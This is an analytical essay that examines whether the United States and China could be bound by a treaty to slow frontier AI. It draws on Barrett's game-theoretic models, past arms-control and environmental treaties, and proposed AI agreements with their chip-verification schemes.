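In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. Ipsos surveys people in China online, so its sample overrepresents educated city dwellers, and the question was about products rather than superintelligence. In 2023, a Beijing research centre led by Zeng Yi, a scientist who favours limits on AI, asked several hundred people in China about the proposed six-month pause. Only about a quarter supported pausing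 the training of giant models, though a large majority wanted an ethics and safety framework for them. Respondents chose to take part, so they may not represent the country. This evidence is limited, but it suggests that the Chinese government is under less public pressure to slow down than the American one.

Public opinion doesn't bind either government. Large majorities of Americans have told pollsters since 2023 that they want AI development to slow down, but Congress has not passed a law to slow it. Roussel and colleagues cite President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to share safety test results with the government, as one sign that states are taking the danger more seriously. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

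Public opinion can still matter when people feel the harm themselves, as they did when fallout from nuclear tests caused alarm in the 1950s. Li observed that AI's use of electricity and land, and its effects on jobs, had become issues in the American midterm campaign, and that Trump was using the contest with China to resist domestic calls for a slowdown. That argument may work with voters who fear superintelligence, because they have reason to care who builds it. It should work less well with voters who oppose data centres because of their electricity bills, since building more data centres in China would not lower those bills.

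## How treaties have brought rivals in

Premise 4 of the objection from rivals is that no arrangement can bind them. If so, it would hardly matter if Washington and Beijing both preferred to slow down, because neither could rely on the other. Max More drew this conclusion from one case, the spread of nuclear weapons. The wider record of treaties is more mixed. Some have brought in nearly every state, while others collapsed or had members that hid large violations.

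### Why a state would join

No police force can make a sovereign state join a treaty or keep to it. The economist Scott Barrett therefore reasoned in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) that a treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member does better by joining than by staying out, and better by complying than by cheating.

*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) uses a simple model of cooperation between states, illustrated here with invented numbers. Ten identical states each decide whether to restrain themselves. A state that does so loses 10 but provides a benefit of 3 to every state, including itself. If only one state restrains itself, it has a net loss of 7. If all ten do, each receives 30 and loses 10, for a net gain of 20. This is a prisoner's dilemma with ten players, because each state is better off by 7 if it carries on, whatever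 the others do.

If a treaty takes effect once four states have joined, each of the four members gains 2 (12 minus 10), and each of the six outsiders gains the full 12. No member wants to leave, because the treaty would lapse and it would lose its 2. No outsider wants to join, because its gain would fall from 12 to 5. The treaty is therefore stable at four members, with a total gain of 80 out of a possible 200.

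The negotiators could try to do better by requiring all ten states to join. Each state would then choose between a gain of 20 and nothing. But if one refused, the other nine could still gain 17 each by going ahead without it, so they would change the rule. A state that knows this can safely refuse. The same problem arises with any minimum above four. At four, the threat to give up is believable, because the three remaining members would each lose 1 by continuing. According to standard theory, fear of retaliation can hold any number of patient players together, but Barrett points out that the theory does not account for diplomats renegotiating.

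A treaty between two states is always stable in this model, because if either leaves, the other has no reason to continue. With more states, the outcome depends on the benefit of restraint. In the table, the cost stays at 10 while the benefit varies.

| Benefit of one state's restraint to each state | Members of a stable treaty | Total gain from that treaty | Total gain if all ten joined |
|---|---|---|---|
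| 1.1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 4 | 80 | 200 |
| 6 | 2 | 100 | 500 |

Barrett concluded that voluntary treaties achieve full membership only when it brings little benefit. When the stakes are high, a few members would act without the others, so the others can stay out and rely on them.

A penalty for staying out changes this. If an outsider loses more than 7, each state is always better off joining, and all ten stay in. But penalties such as trade bans also hurt the states that impose them, so outsiders may not believe the threat. In the economist David McEvoy's model, where enforcement is costly, treaties are worthwhile less often but attract more members when they do form.

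A trade penalty also tends to be weak at first, because it grows with the number of members. If an outsider loses 1 for each member that refuses to trade with it, a state gains by joining only when at least eight others are already in. A minimum-participation clause can solve this. If the treaty binds nobody until nine have signed, a state can sign early without the risk of acting almost alone, and a tenth will then want to join. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, note that most environmental treaties have such a clause.

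Barrett argued that a penalty large enough to keep states in a treaty will also make them comply, because the worst a cheating member can do is behave like an outsider. In his model, every state can see what the others do. A state that cheats in secret gets an outsider's benefits without the penalty, and such cheating is a much greater worry with weapons than with most pollution.

### When one defector is enough

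In Barrett's example, each additional member does the same amount of good, which may not be true of a dangerous technology. Suppose that each of ten states developing it creates a separate 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. The overall chance is then 80 per cent. It falls only to 62 per cent if four states stop, and is still 15 per cent if nine stop. A four-member treaty, which achieved 40 per cent of the possible gain in Barrett's example, would remove less than a quarter of the danger here.

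The extreme case is what Barrett calls a "weakest link" problem, in which success depends on the state that does least. Anomaly's review of Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (*Book Review*, 2009) gives the example of polio, which the world can eradicate only if every country does its part. Such problems are easier in one respect, because no state can enjoy the benefit while leaving the work to others. If all ten states see the danger in the same way, they are in an assurance game. But the treaty has to win over the most reluctant state, which may not believe in the danger.

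A penalty that persuades nine out of ten states to join a treaty would almost entirely succeed in protecting the ozone layer. It could fail almost entirely against a self-replicating organism, because one state's refusal could be enough to cause the disaster. The other states could pay the last one to join, and a high price could be worth paying to prevent that. But more states might then refuse to join in the hope of being paid.

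### Four treaties and their members

The four treaties below brought rivals in by different means. Nearly every state has joined three of them, but states have complied with some far better than others.

| Treaty | In force since | Members | Main absentees | Known violators or violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 1989 | 198, including every UN member | None | Late phase-out in Russia, illegal production in China |
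| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 1963 | About 125 | France, China | Fallout from underground tests crossed borders |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1975 | Nearly 190 | Israel, Egypt | Soviet Union, South Africa, Iraq |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1970 | 191, counting North Korea | India, Pakistan, Israel | Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Syria, Iran |

### The Montreal Protocol

CFCs, chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone layer that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway restricted their use in spray cans in the late 1970s. Most other producers carried on, and after a dip, world production rose again. But the early restrictions helped indirectly. They made American manufacturers fear stricter rules at home that their foreign competitors would escape, and in 1986 the manufacturers came out in favour of international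 limits.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 took effect once at least 11 states accounting for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it. It barred members from trading in CFCs with non-members. Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, explains why outsiders believed this threat. When some countries stop making a chemical, production tends to move to countries where it is still legal. Members had to restrict trade anyway to prevent that shift, so it was in their own interest to impose the penalty.

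Poorer countries had done little to cause the problem and could not easily afford to solve it. China and India stayed out until the richer members agreed in 1990 to create a fund to pay for the change. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and the fund has since approved more than $4 billion of projects. In Barrett's view, the payments also made it fair to threaten poor countries with trade penalties.

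When Russia warned in the 1990s that it would miss its deadline under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty's other members hinted that they would restrict its trade, and donors later paid to close its CFC factories. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Air samples from South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China, and within about two years emissions had fallen again. Scientists could detect the violation without entering a Chinese factory because the gas drifted across the border.

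Barrett cautions that the ban on CFCs was an unusually easy case, because the benefit was so large compared with the cost that every industrial country would have wanted to ban them even if no others did. Anomaly adds that CFCs, unlike fossil fuels, had cheap and effective substitutes. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change set emissions limits for only 38 wealthy countries and had no penalty for staying out. The United States never ratified it, and Canada later withdrew.

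A broad trade penalty would be harder to use against greenhouse gases, since making almost any product emits some. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, proposed separate agreements for individual gases instead. Members of the Montreal Protocol did something like this in 2016, when they agreed to phase down HFCs, greenhouse gases that had replaced CFCs.

### The Partial Test Ban Treaty

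The treaty that followed the collapse of the first nuclear test moratorium bans explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but permits them underground. Negotiators wanted a complete ban but could not agree on how to check for underground tests, which were easy to confuse with earthquakes. In early 1963 the United States asked for at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and Nikita Khrushchev offered three. They settled for banning the tests that each side could detect from outside, as Sinha pointed out in The New Indian Express.

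No American, Soviet or British atmospheric test is known to have taken place since the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. Radioactive debris from some underground tests did cross borders, which the treaty forbids. In 1979 an American satellite saw a double flash over the southern ocean that may have been a secret test by Israel, which had joined the treaty. Israel has never confirmed it. France and China refused to sign, but France stopped testing in the atmosphere in 1974, after Australia and New Zealand had taken it to court, and China stopped in 1980.

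The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the development of nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after signing it than before, almost all of them underground. Banning only the part of an activity that others can detect works if that part causes most of the danger, but otherwise the work moves to where they can't detect it.

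### The Biological Weapons Convention

Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union asked for inspections when they negotiated the treaty banning biological weapons. The United States had already given up its own. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union could have vetoed any investigation of its secret programme there. South Africa also developed biological weapons in the 1980s while it was a member of the treaty. Iraq joined in 1991 but hid much of its programme until 1995.

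Members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating an inspection system in 1995. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft because it thought inspections would not catch cheats but could expose secrets of its drug companies and biological defences. Members have since relied mainly on voluntary annual reports, which many of them don't submit.

Most members of the biological weapons ban probably comply, though nobody can be sure. According to Barrett, scholars disagree about what a high rate of compliance shows. The lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes thought that states feel bound by the treaties they sign. George Downs and his colleagues replied that states mostly sign treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. The biological weapons ban fits the second view better, because most members did not want the weapons and the state that wanted them most built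 them despite the ban.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is openly unequal. The five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 may keep their arsenals, although they promise to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members may not have nuclear weapons, and in return they may use civilian nuclear technology under inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

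Alliances and export controls outside the treaty made this bargain more attractive. Allies such as West Germany and Japan could rely on American protection, and in the 1970s the United States used South Korea's dependence on that protection to make it abandon a secret weapons programme. After India tested a device in 1974, using material from a Canadian reactor, the main exporters of nuclear technology agreed to restrict their sales. Their rules penalised countries outside the treaty, but only while the exporters were willing to enforce them. In 2008 they exempted India, which had become a valuable customer and partner but remained outside the treaty.

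In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 states might have nuclear weapons by 1975. Nine have them today. South Africa dismantled six finished bombs before it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. As More argued, some states got the bomb despite the treaty, but he inferred too much from this, because dozens of others could have built one and did not. It is hard to know how many held back because of the treaty. Some had little interest in a bomb, and others wanted American protection more than a bomb of their own.

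The known violations led to better inspections. Before the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors visited only the sites that Iraq had declared, and they missed a large secret programme. The IAEA later gained the right to visit undeclared sites in states that accept an additional agreement. North Korea used another weakness in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a clause that lets members withdraw at three months' notice. It announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

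The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly restrains states that did not already have nuclear weapons. It may have slowed the spread of these weapons considerably, but it did not require the five recognized nuclear-weapon states to stop first, and none of them has given up its arsenal. The treaty is therefore better evidence that powerful states can keep a technology from others than that they can agree to give it up themselves.

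### When inspections expose too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that inspections are the main obstacle to arms control. Two rivals that arm against each other could save money by agreeing to the same balance of power without the weapons, yet they seldom do. Fear of secret cheating does not fully explain this, because each could let the other's inspectors go anywhere. But inspectors with that access would also learn where a country is weak.

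In Coe and Vaynman's model, inspections under an agreement must be open enough to make cheating too risky, but must not reveal so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. For example, cheating might stop being worthwhile at a 70 per cent chance of being caught. No agreement is then possible if a state can safely allow only enough access for a 50 per cent chance, but many are possible if it can allow enough for 80 per cent. Coe and Vaynman find that without this conflict between transparency and security, rivals could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat.

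Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq, which had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. The office responsible for hiding the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and inspectors wanted to search the palaces where he lived. He had reason to fear the inspectors, because the CIA had placed agents in their teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Many American officials took his obstruction as proof that he had weapons. Coe and Vaynman believe that full inspections would have prevented the 2003 war. This seems too confident, because removing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998.

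Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces partly because they would show how weak it was. The head of the navy worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard", since France might then have doubted that Britain could defend it as promised. The great powers never agreed on limits for armies or air forces. Such limits would also have required especially intrusive inspections, because a factory that made civilian aircraft could soon make bombers.

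Joy's rule of thumb matters because when forbidden work looks like permitted work, inspectors have to examine more of it more closely, and they learn more that has nothing to do with the treaty. Negotiators could avoid this by banning the permitted work too. Coe and Vaynman note that the interwar powers could have outlawed all motor vehicles, a ban that would have been easy to check but would have done enormous harm to civilian life. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe the same dilemma for almost any technology with both military and civilian uses.

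Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The figure doesn't measure how much of that spending better inspections could have prevented.

### How negotiators got round the problem

The simplest way to bring rivals in was to limit weapons that each side could count without the other's permission. In 1922 the naval powers capped their battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could see them. The limits restrained the most expensive warships for over a decade before Japan left the system in the 1930s, even though many admirals expected battleships to decide the next war. In the 1960s an American proposal to freeze the number of nuclear missiles failed. A similar agreement, SALT I, succeeded in 1972, and Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to spy satellites, which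 had since made it possible to count missile silos from space.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 covered missiles carried on trucks, which satellites could easily miss. The United States first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most secret factories. The two sides agreed on narrower inspections, including permanent monitoring of a single missile plant in each country. A sensor at the Soviet plant could detect whether a missile leaving it was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The Soviet leadership came to suspect that its generals opposed inspections mainly because inspectors would find waste and incompetence. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles.

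The sensor was only part of the reason for success. Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in 1985 and wanted an agreement. Vaynman's 2026 book argues that uncertainty caused by domestic changes, such as a new leader, can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*.

The 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme put inspectors mainly in civilian plants, where they would learn little about Iran's defences. These plants were also the best places to look, because enriching uranium takes large facilities and a long time, while the final work on a bomb could be hidden on a military base. The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits, but this did not stop the United States from withdrawing in 2018.

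A neutral inspector can help if both sides trust it to report violations and nothing else, but that trust is fragile. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran accused the IAEA of helping its enemies and suspended cooperation. Whether or not the accusation was fair, other governments can see the risk of opening a site to inspectors when an enemy may later attack it.

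### What each device requires

| Device | Where it helped | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum number of members | Montreal Protocol | Enough states that would join if others did |
| Penalty on outsiders | Montreal Protocol, nuclear export controls | Outsiders that need the trade, and members with their own reason to restrict it |
| Payments | Montreal Protocol | Rich members that gain more from wider membership than it costs them |
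| Substitutes | Montreal Protocol | A safer technology that does nearly the same job |
| Ban on visible activities only | Partial Test Ban Treaty, SALT I | Most of the danger must come from what others can see |
| Limited inspections | INF Treaty, Iran agreement | A way to detect violations without learning much else |
| Security guarantees | Non-Proliferation Treaty | A protector that the state believes |

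Penalties and payments do the most to spread restraint from a few states to many, because they change what an outsider gains by carrying on. The order in which negotiators use them may matter. In a model of climate agreements, *Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas* finds that rewards work best while few cooperate and that penalties become useful later. The Montreal Protocol's negotiators wrote in the trade penalty first and added the fund three years later, so rewards evidently don't have to come first when substitutes are cheap. Penalties are weakest against a state that wants a technology for its survival, such as North Korea, which has endured decades of sanctions rather than give up its nuclear weapons.

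Sceptics doubt that any device works against a determined rival. National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group, argues that hostile states will not limit the weapons they consider critical, and that Washington is slow to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. The INF Treaty gives this some support, since the United States publicly accused Russia of violating it in 2014 but did not leave until 2019. But by then the treaty had kept a whole class of missiles out of Europe for a quarter of a century. A state can benefit from a treaty that eventually fails if it notices the failure in time to respond.

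How much time a treaty's members have to respond to cheating depends on the technology. A navy needed years to build a battleship, so its rivals could wait for clear evidence before they started building too. Members would have to detect cheating much sooner if a rival could finish a weapon in weeks, or if an organism could spread from a single release. That would require more intrusive inspections than any of these treaties had.

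The record therefore contradicts premise 4 as a general rule, but it is less reassuring about the hardest cases. Treaties have bound rivals most successfully when the technology had a cheap substitute, when outsiders could see violations, or when the leading powers kept what they already had. No treaty described here made all the leading powers give up a technology they thought would decide the next war. The naval treaties came closest, but they only capped the number of battleships.

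## Proposed agreements to limit AI

No treaty restricts the development of frontier AI, but several people have proposed one. It would have to work under the conditions in which earlier treaties were weakest, because the leading powers would be giving up a technology they think may be decisive, and the forbidden work looks much like ordinary commercial work.

### Four proposals

The last step of Amodei's September plan is coordination with China, which he divides into four levels. The lowest is a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons and the highest is a full pause. The third is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which he compares to the SALT agreements on nuclear missiles. He would keep American export controls in place while the two sides talked.

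The lowest level should be the easiest to reach, since neither government wants terrorists to use its models to make a plague. But an agreement at that level would not affect the race between them. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggests similarly modest first steps, such as agreeing on which safety concerns are urgent and sharing some research.

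The speed limit would affect the race, but it is much harder to check. Sinha objected in The New Indian Express that satellites could count the missiles SALT capped, but nobody can count a rate of self-improvement. The waiting period that Amodei proposed in November for American law partly answers this objection, because an inspector would need to establish only when a company finished a model and whether anyone had used it for research too soon. The inspector would still need access to the company's internal records, which neither government is likely to give the other's officials.

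The AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a more detailed scheme called Plan A in July 2026. The project's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a story about what governments should do, not a forecast. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without government action, and Plan A delays it until 2040. The United States and China agree in 2029 not to race. AI continues to advance under joint regulation until 2035, when it reaches the level of the best human experts. The two countries then stop advancing it for five years to work on safety, and resume in 2040.

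During the pause, each side declares its computing power, and inspectors count chips and audit data centres. Training takes place only in audited clusters, and researchers work in the open. The two governments bring in other countries mainly by controlling the supply of chips.

Plan A's designers considered a permanent pause and rejected it. According to hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*, they thought it would almost certainly collapse within years or decades, and the race might then resume in worse circumstances. They also thought somebody would be more likely to build superintelligence in secret the longer a pause lasted.

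*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) contains a full draft treaty. It was written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that expects superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 is thought to have used, and monitor runs above 10^22. It would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect. People could keep using existing AI.

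Under MIRI's draft, owners would have to place any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, a model from 2022, under monitoring. The threshold is low because, at normal efficiency, 16 of these chips would need about five years to reach the draft's training limit, while 10,000 would reach it in about three days. States outside the treaty would get no advanced chips. If one of them seemed close to building superintelligence, members could sabotage its facilities as a last resort. The restrictions would end when experts agreed that they knew how to keep superintelligence under control.

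The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed a smaller commitment. Governments would agree in advance on signs that AI had begun to improve itself rapidly. When those signs appeared, the United States would pause frontier development for about a month and call an international convention to draft treaties for what came next. A country with a six-month lead would keep most of it after a month's pause, so the objection that rivals would carry on has little force against the pause itself. The objection applies in full to whatever the convention proposes, and a month is very little time to answer it, given that SALT I took two and a half years to negotiate.

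| | Amodei's ladder | Plan A | MIRI's draft treaty | MacAskill's convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | United States, other democracies, China | United States and China, then other countries | Coalition led by the United States and China | United States first, then the states that attend |
| What it limits | AI-assisted bioweapons at the bottom, all frontier development at the top | Development beyond the best human experts | Training above 10^24 operations, and some research | Frontier development, briefly |
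| How parties check | Evaluators inside companies | Chip counts, audited data centres, open research | Chip tracking, monitored clusters, whistleblowers | For the convention to decide |
| States outside | Export controls | Control of chip supply | No chips, sabotage as a last resort | For the convention to decide |
| How it ends | Only the full pause needs an end | Restart in 2040 | Experts agree that control methods work | After about a month, unless states agree on more |

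All four proposals partly accept the objection, since none would have the United States stop indefinitely while China carried on. The AI Futures Project comes closest to proposing that. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) argued that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it was serious, and then negotiate either Plan A or MIRI's treaty. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he argued, the United States should resume as slowly as it could without losing and try to slow China down, an approach he calls Plan B.

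This restraint begins unilaterally and later becomes conditional, much as Osgood recommended during the Cold War. Lifland thinks an agreement is probably necessary because making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. His group estimates that even a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by only three and a half to five months.

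### Counting chips and checking their work

Inspectors would start with the chips. Each government would declare how many advanced chips it had and where they were, and inspectors would check the declaration against manufacturers' records and the hardware itself. This is easier because the industry is concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips sold outside China, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Smuggled chips and those made in China would be harder to count, because smugglers falsify sales records and China controls the records of chips made there.

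The summary *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) says the scheme aims to track 98.5 per cent of chips, which would leave 1.5 per cent untracked. In Gan's main case, a follower with the equivalent of 1.7 per cent of the leader's computing power could still catch a halted leader, largely by copying. A secret project that gathered nearly all the untracked chips could be about as dangerous as that follower, though it would have trouble hiding so many in one place.

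Inspectors would then look for undeclared data centres. Analysts already track the largest ones from satellite images, building permits and electricity supply. These methods work less well for smaller sites. A site with 10,000 H100 chips needs roughly 14 megawatts, including cooling, which is about as much as a medium-sized factory and just over 1% of what a gigawatt data centre uses. An owner could also divide the chips among several buildings, although training one model across distant sites is slower and harder.

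The least developed part of verification is checking what the chips are used for, which can't be learned from their location alone. In one design, a developer regularly saves a model's state during training and gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of each saved copy, which commits the developer to that record. The inspectors later choose a stretch of the training at random, repeat it on a machine both sides trust, and check that the result matches the record. The developer must also account for the rest of the chips' time to show that no other training took place. Researchers have tested versions of this design on small models, and other researchers have found ways to fool some of them. Nobody has shown that the design works on a frontier model whose owner is trying to cheat.

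Reinforcement learning makes it harder to tell training from ordinary use, because a model being trained this way spends much of its time producing answers, just as it does when serving customers. Other designs would limit the connections between chips so that a cluster could run models but not easily train large ones, or would put sealed monitoring devices on the chips. Some researchers have suggested that each party hold a digital key to the others' AI infrastructure, which it could withhold to stop that infrastructure from running. That would enforce an agreement as well as verify it, but a government would have to trust that its rival could not use the key in a crisis.

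People could reveal violations that technical monitoring misses. An agreement could require governments to protect whistleblowers and let inspectors interview researchers, and intelligence agencies would keep spying in any case. A secret frontier project needs skilled staff, any of whom might talk. But the Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people and stayed largely hidden for almost two decades, so relying on human sources is best as a supplement to technical monitoring.

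Several weak methods of detection can be fairly strong in combination. If chip counts, data-centre inspections and informants each had an independent 30 per cent chance of exposing a secret project within a year, there would be a 66 per cent chance that at least one would expose it. The real chance may be lower, because a state that can hide from one method may also be able to hide from the others.

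| Method | What people have done | What exists only as a design |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Makers keep sales records, and Nvidia has announced location tracking | A full count that rivals could check |
| Finding data centres | Analysts track large sites from outside | Reliable detection of small or scattered sites |
| Checking computation | Researchers have tested methods on small models | Checks on frontier training that protect secrets |
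| Access to people | Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators | The same access for a rival state's inspectors |
| Stopping a violator | Nothing comparable | Shared keys to AI infrastructure |

Leicht and Singer (2026) wrote in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that the science of verification was nascent and that it was not yet clear what was technically possible. Plan A allows one to two years to develop the technology, so governments that wanted an agreement in 2029 would need to start work by 2027 or 2028. Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether slowing AI would do more good than harm, but in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* they want the United States to fund this work now. The research costs little compared with a pause, and without it a government that later sought an agreement would have no way to verify compliance.

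Better instruments won't remove the conflict that Coe and Vaynman found between transparency and security. Data centres hold trade secrets, customers' data and, increasingly, military work. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of the treaty they propose.

### Why an agreement may weaken with time

Gan studied a pause in which two countries, a leader and a follower, stop improving their AI but their computing power keeps growing. The gap between their models stays the same, but the follower has more chips every month. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the follower would need to match the leader's existing models if it secretly resumed development. Gan concludes that such agreements are time-limited.

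His example uses the follower from his main catch-up case, which at first would need 12 months to reach a halted leader. After a year of pausing, a secret project would catch up in 8.61 months, and after two years, in 5.74 months. A country that expected to have a year to discover cheating and respond would have less than half that time after two years.

Gan then asks how much monitoring would be enough to deter cheating, and whether the two countries would pay for it. Each country's payoff is 2.5 if both pause, 1 if both race, 3.2 if it cheats and the other fails to respond in time, and 0.6 if it pauses while the other cheats. These payoffs make the game a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both would cheat. If a country discovers cheating in time, it restarts its own programme and both race again.

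Imperfect monitoring can remove the temptation to cheat. With a 32 per cent chance of exposure, a cheat can expect 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, which is no better than keeping the agreement. But the inspectors must achieve those odds before the follower catches up. If the follower can catch up in half the time, the inspectors must work twice as fast, which costs twice as much in Gan's model. Neither country will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring, because that is how much more each gets from pausing together than from racing.

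| Months into the pause | Months a secret project needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring to each country | The most each country would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.50 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.50 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.50 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.50 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 1.50 |

The cost of monitoring reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls to 6.89 months. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for them. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last until at least month 31.8. Gan's pause is due to end at month 36, and a secret project that began after month 31.8 could not catch up by then. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement would never begin.

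These dates depend heavily on assumptions. Gan bases the payoffs on the values he gives to survival and strategic control, and says that no evidence guides those values. He assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm, that a country restarts as soon as it discovers cheating, and that the follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. The agreement ends in month 10.9 instead of month 18.9 if restarting is delayed by two months, or if computing power doubles every three months instead of six. If the follower's time to respond shrinks as computing power grows, the agreement can end as early as month 12.4.

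The date also depends on how strong the follower is. The agreement lasts eight months if the follower has about 7 per cent of the leader's computing power, which is close to the Institute for Progress's estimate of the gap between laboratories. At Parrack's ratio of 3.5 to 1, the agreement could barely start. A leader that wants a long agreement therefore has some reason to keep its advantage, as Amodei proposes, but the follower has to accept that advantage first.

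Cheating on a pause might not decide the outcome. In Gan's calibration, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still finishes first after it restarts. Cheating therefore helps the follower only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the follower can use it as a weapon.

A more serious difficulty is that the danger that makes an agreement worth having can also make its main penalty unusable. In the scenario behind Gan's calibration, a race carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. The leader would therefore rather wait than join a race, so its threat to restart if inspectors find a violation is not believable, and monitoring deters nobody. The threat becomes believable only after six months of safety research have made a race less deadly, and the agreement then works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

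Some measures could make an agreement last longer. If both countries do the same amount of safety research and inspectors can verify it, pausing becomes more valuable to each, and the agreement in the example lasts until month 25.5. Gan treats the growth of computing power as given, but negotiators could limit that too. In his model, the agreement would stop weakening over time if the stock of chips stopped growing. If both countries feared catastrophe enough to make this an assurance game, inspectors would only have to reassure each side that the other was pausing.

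Plan A's pause would last 60 months, more than three times as long as the agreement in Gan's main example. Plan A also calls for open research. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* argues that openness would let people learn which methods are dangerous and stop using them. But openness would also help the follower copy the leader, which in Gan's model shortens the time available to respond.

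### How an agreement would end

Governments will hesitate to accept limits if they don't know when the limits will be lifted. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys how earlier treaties dealt with this, including those on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the ozone layer. None of these treaties names conditions that would end the whole treaty. They mainly set rules for a state that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

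A treaty on AI needs such conditions more, since most of its supporters want the benefits of advanced AI eventually. Finke assumes that members would cap the computing power used in training and raise the cap in stages, and judges possible conditions for raising it by four standards. The most important is accuracy, or how well a condition tracks the real danger, followed by respect for national sovereignty, ease of verification and precedent.

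A fixed end date for the limits is easy to verify, but reaching it doesn't show that AI has become safe. Developers can also prepare for that date by stockpiling chips and planning their next models, so that progress jumps when the treaty ends. Plan A's restart in 2040 would carry this risk if the two governments kept to the date regardless of what they had learned.

A panel of experts, as in MIRI's draft, could judge the danger directly, but governments might disagree with it. One government might worry most about unemployment and another about losing control of AI, and either might refuse to let the panel decide. Companies with billions at stake would lobby the panel's members. Finke also considers mathematical proofs that an AI system is safe. These would be harder to dispute, but nobody can yet produce one for a frontier model.

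He recommends a combination in which the limits would first apply for a fixed period, while a new international organisation works out the conditions for relaxing them. This postpones the hardest negotiation until governments know more, but they would have to join without knowing what the conditions will be.

Members could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. Finke gives the example of a country outside the treaty that buys enough chips to match the members and starts building a data centre to house the chips. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so he recommends four months' notice, which would let members respond before the data centre was finished. That is shorter than the notice in most of the 86 agreements he used for comparison. Open withdrawal is less dangerous than secret cheating, since the other members know from the first day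 and can restart at the same time. But a state may prepare in secret and give notice only when it is ready, as North Korea did when it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Doing without consent

If China or another rival refused to sign, the remaining options would be to deny it the means to build advanced AI or to threaten it. Few countries make advanced chips and the machines that produce them, so the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could together cut off nearly any country. Anthropic wants democracies to use this advantage to lead in AI and shape the rules that govern it.

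Such a coalition could control most third countries, because they have no chip industry of their own. If China had already joined an agreement, this would solve much of the problem of non-members. If China had not joined, the coalition could only gain time, because denying China chips also gives it a stronger reason to make its own. The coalition would also have to restrain its own members. If they used their advantage to race, the coalition would have slowed China without reducing the danger from its members' own AI.

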